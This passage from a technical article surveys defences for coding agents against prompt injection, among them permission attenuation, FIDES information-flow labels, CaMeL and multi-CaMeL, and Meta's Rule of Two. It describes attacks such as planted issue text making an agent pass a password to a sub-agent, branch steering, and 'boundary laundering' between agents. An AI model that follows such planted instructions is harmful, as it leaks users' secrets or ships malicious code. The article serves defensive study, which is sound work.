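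AgentCap's tests give some idea of how much limiting an agent's authority reduces task completion. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared it with Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates a policy for each task. With no attack under way, agents completed 78.4% of tasks under AgentCap's handwritten policies and 68.0% under Progent's generated ones, which often left out legitimate calls and so blocked them. The comparison favours AgentCap because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had read descriptions of the test tasks before writing its policies. Even so, AgentCap lowered the completion rate on tasks without attacks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

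Each wrongly refused call interrupts somebody or makes the agent try another way. In AgentCap, every refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and one refusal cuts it to 0.56. Each normal action then closes 1% of the gap to 1. The example bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so by these formulas a single mistaken refusal would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions.

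Missing permissions are less disruptive further down the tree of agents, because a parent can grant any permission it holds without asking the user. If a research sub-agent turns out to need the test suite, for example, its parent already has that permission and can start a new child with it. This makes it practical to give children very narrow permissions and adjust them as the work proceeds. But the parent is also a model, and if it approves every request, its children are limited only by the parent's own permissions.

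## Keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions

Narrow permissions for each sub-agent don't stop a leak that involves two of them. Suppose the failing test needs a database. The developer's agent starts one sub-agent to read the project's private settings file and another to look up an error message on the web. The first has no network access, and the second can't open the settings file. But the developer's agent reads both sub-agents' reports and writes their tasks. If a sentence planted in the issue leads it to copy the database password into the second sub-agent's task, the password can leave the machine even though neither sub-agent has exceeded its permissions.

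Attenuation doesn't stop the password from leaking, because it limits only the authority a parent agent passes down, and the password is data. Surapani and colleagues track authority and data separately, with a delegation graph that records who gave authority to whom and a provenance graph that records where content came from and where it can go. An issue tracker belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to use it and it also contains text from strangers. A harness that checks only the delegation graph will approve every step of the leak.

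### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control covers the second graph. The harness labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before an action. The idea is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for agents that persist across requests, traces it to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps secrets from people who aren't authorized to read them, and the Biba model, which keeps unreliable data from influencing important actions.

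Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that does both. A label can say whether data is trusted and who may read it. Anything made from two pieces of data is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

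The labels in the database example would develop like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The issue | No | Anyone |
| The settings reader's report | Yes | The developer |
| The parent's context after reading all three | No | The developer |
| The task the parent writes for the web researcher | No | The developer |
| The researcher's web request | No | The developer |

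FIDES can apply two checks before a tool call. The first lets data out only if everyone who can see the destination is allowed to read it, so the harness refuses the web request. It would refuse even if the parent had disguised the password, because the label depends on what the parent has read, not on a search for the password. The second check allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. Both checks depend on the harness keeping the label at each hand-off. If it treated the researcher's task as new text from a trusted parent, the password would get out.

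The same label would also block a harmless search for the error message. Once the parent has read the password, everything it writes is restricted too, and after a few such reports the agent can hardly do anything. FIDES reduces this problem by putting restricted results into variables. The parent sees only the variable's name, so its context keeps its old label, and it can still pass the variable to a tool allowed to receive the contents.

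When the parent agent needs information about the hidden data, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and the harness forces the answer into a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may release a yes-or-no answer because it carries at most one bit. But 128 such answers could in principle reveal a 128-bit key, so the policy also needs a limit on the total number of bits released.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks got through without the policy checks, so hiding data in variables was not enough. FIDES completed more tasks on average than a basic agent when both enforced policies, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks switched off, FIDES's added components lowered performance by 6.3% relative to the basic agent.

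FIDES blocks direct copying of secrets, but an agent's choices can still reveal information about them. For example, if the agent contacts one website when a secret setting is on and another when it is off, an observer learns the setting. Costa and colleagues chose not to block this because they would essentially have to ban publicly visible actions after the agent has used a secret.

### How CaMeL plans before it reads

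CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines labels with a stricter division of work. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads that text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives a clear account of the design. If a developer asked such a system to run the test named in an issue, it would work roughly as follows:

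1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the issue, extracts the test's name, runs that test and reports the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a labelled variable that the planning model doesn't see.
3. The program gives the issue's text to the reading model, which returns the name of a test.
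4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the security policies to the labelled values.

A sentence in the issue can't add a step that uploads the developer's keys, because the program was complete before any model read the issue. The sentence can still make the model that reads it return the wrong test name.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may influence which of the planned branches runs, but it can't create a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, demonstrates that attackers can still exploit this influence through "branch steering", using false information to push the agent down a legitimate branch they prefer. If a coding plan includes "merge the change if the tests pass", a false report of passing tests could get the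 change merged.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL's guarantee also assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several permitted flows may still combine into a leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of these designs, found that the interpreter can leave a variable labelled as trusted when an untrusted condition determined its value.

In its original AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that filter the available tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it, with a relatively small drop in completed tasks. Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because newer models resist many of the same attacks unaided. CaMeLoT extends the design with temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its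 policies only when the program reaches a tool call.

### When a parent passes planted text to a child

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent delegates work to another. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database entry contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and added an email to an outside address.

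They call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has some request that breaks the guarantee, even if each agent satisfies it on its own. A coding agent that hands work to sub-agents is usually a system of this kind.

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of labelled variables. The message contains the instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The variables carry everything else, and the sub-agent's planning model can't read them. For example, a parent agent could tell a sub-agent to search for the function named in a variable without exposing the sub-agent's planning model to text from the issue.

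The researchers tested the repair on a version of AgentDojo with sub-agents, using 949 attacks for each model and configuration. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
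| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary CaMeL. Every attack that got past it used boundary laundering, but there were only about nine, so this benchmark is weak evidence of how much the repair adds. An attacker who knew about the gap would probably succeed more often. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL is not evidence of good judgment, since the model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and may have been unable to finish many of the attacks.

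The loss in useful work was much larger than the remaining risk in that table. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the strongest models tested, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Better planners seem to lose less under the restrictions, but about 14 points is still a large loss for a developer whose model already resists most attacks.

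### Six design patterns applied to a failing test

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what untrusted text can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table applies each one to the developer's bug.

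| Pattern | Use on the failing test | What planted text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks a fixed command, such as "run the tests", and never sees the result. | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading the issue. | Change the contents of an edit |
| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one issue and answer whether it reports a failing test. | Get its own issue sorted wrongly |
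| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the issue, and the planner handles the answer as a variable. | Make that answer wrong |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, as in CaMeL. | Change values the program uses |
| Context minimization | The model turns a pasted error message into a code search, and the harness then deletes the message. | Influence the search |

The safest patterns are also the most limited. An action selector can run the tests but can't fix anything. Map-reduce works well for sorting a backlog of issues, where each answer can be a single word, but it is less suited to fixing a bug, which usually requires combining information from several places.

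For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the dual-model pattern with strict formatting the safest option. A model without tools would read a third-party library and return a formal description of its functions, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. The coding agent would see only that description, without the explanations and examples that are often the most useful part of the documentation. Issues are even harder to put into a fixed format, because the detail that explains a bug may be one the format didn't allow for.

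### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that doesn't require a new kind of agent. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that fixes a bug from a public issue on the developer's own computer reads untrustworthy input, has access to keys and private data, and can change code. The developer could remove the untrustworthy input by letting the agent read only colleagues' issues. Meta's example of an internal coding agent works this way, filtering data by author and letting people correct wrongly blocked items. The developer could instead run the agent in a container with no keys or private data, or let it propose a patch without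 applying it.

The container is usually the most practical choice, but it doesn't make the session safe. In a November 2025 post, *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. A coding agent in a clean container could still write a security flaw into a patch that the developer then merges. Meta describes the rule as protection against the most severe results of prompt injection, and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

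Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. It might research a library on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Planted text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could not send anything out. For coding, losing the connection removes only part of the third property, because an agent that can edit the internal code can still damage it.

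A harness applying the rule should also count the properties of a parent and all its sub-agents together, as one session, unless it controls what passes between them. In the database example, one sub-agent can access private data and the other can access the network. Each would satisfy the rule on its own, even though the parent connects them.

### Rules for a whole set of skills

The same reasoning applies to skills, which can form a dangerous chain even when each is harmless on its own. Wang and colleagues propose checking all installed skills as a set. When a user adds a skill, the checker combines its capabilities with those of the skills already installed. If this creates a new forbidden combination, the checker warns the user or blocks the installation. A second mode lists the pairs responsible. Both modes take less than a millisecond, even with 1,520 skills.

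The checker is fast enough, but it gives too many warnings. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, someone with 20 skills would get warnings about roughly 42 of the 190 pairs, most of them false alarms. The faster mode warns too rarely because it reports only combinations that are new to the set. After a user accepts one skill that reads files and another that uses the network, further skills of either kind pass without a warning. A coding agent's built-in shell can already do both, so if the checker counted the shell, it would have almost nothing to report.

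A check based on actual data paths is more useful. Li and colleagues suggest not showing the agent the skills in a known dangerous chain together. This should rarely inconvenience anyone, because their program found few working chains among popular skills. In the GitLab example, a developer who wanted to deploy something after reading an issue would start a new session without the issue in its context.

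Untrusted text can carry over into a new session through a file saved in an earlier one. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) covers attacks that use saved material to connect skills in different sessions. Its defence, SkillRelayGuard, is designed for real coding agents, and the evaluation runs 270 attacks on each of Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. In a system with labels, the harness would have to store a file's label with the file and restore the label when another session opens the file.

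Users want some chains to run, and blocking those would make the skills pointless. Wang and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation when data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated one that uses the network. Li and colleagues propose authorization gates at risky hand-offs. A good prompt would name the source and the effect, such as "Text from a public issue chose the project that this skill will run." The user could judge that much more easily than a request to approve the deployment skill, and would see it only when a chain makes a risky hand-off.

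*SkillGuard* (2026) instead blocks any action outside the permissions a skill declares. This limits a skill that does more than it claims, but not a chain of skills that all keep to their declarations. In the evaluation, Claude Code resisted some attacks by refusing or asking the user, but others failed because it was less successful at complex skill tasks in general. A low attack success rate can therefore partly reflect weak performance, so a defence should be judged on how well the agent does ordinary work as well as on blocked attacks.

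### Why coding is a hard case

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that a fixed sequence of actions can solve, whatever the data, from tasks where the next step depends on the data. Sending three emails to a colleague is the first kind. Debugging is nearly always the second, because an agent may open a file in response to an error message and find something there that requires it to open another. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that most failures under CaMeL came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Computer use has the same difficulty, and the CaMeL variant for it kept at most 57% of the performance of larger models, even with five attempts.

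CaMeL's planner also needs the format of a tool's output before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to every tool description and consider this a modest, one-time job. Doing the same for a shell would be much harder, because each program's output has a different format. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than lighter defences that use prompts or filters.

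Wrong labels can be worse than strict ones because the harness enforces them as if they were correct. If a developer pastes a stranger's bug report into the request, FIDES and CaMeL both treat it as the developer's own words. A file in the repository may look trusted even though it arrived in an outsider's pull request. Skills are especially hard to label because an agent is supposed to follow their instructions. A marketplace skill labeled untrusted can't direct any important action, but labeling it trusted gives the user's authority to anyone who takes over the skill.

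Developers will also want to relax labels that get in the way. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says the field still lacks principled rules for doing this safely. *The LLMbda Calculus* advises reviewers to concentrate on these exceptions, because they remove part of the system's guarantee.

The hardest problem is that a coding agent can turn untrusted text into code and then run it. Planted text that changes the body of an email produces a misleading email, but planted text that changes a patch is executed when the agent runs its tests. The attacker's code can therefore run even when the agent follows its plan exactly. A policy against running anything derived from untrusted text would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from testing a fix for a bug that a stranger reported.

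The harness can run such code only in a sandbox without secrets or network access, and label all its output as untrusted. But a person still has to decide whether to trust the fix when it's time to merge it into the main branch, and that decision depends on how well the fix is reviewed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent might add a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of installing the package itself, and the developer then installs it when the build fails.
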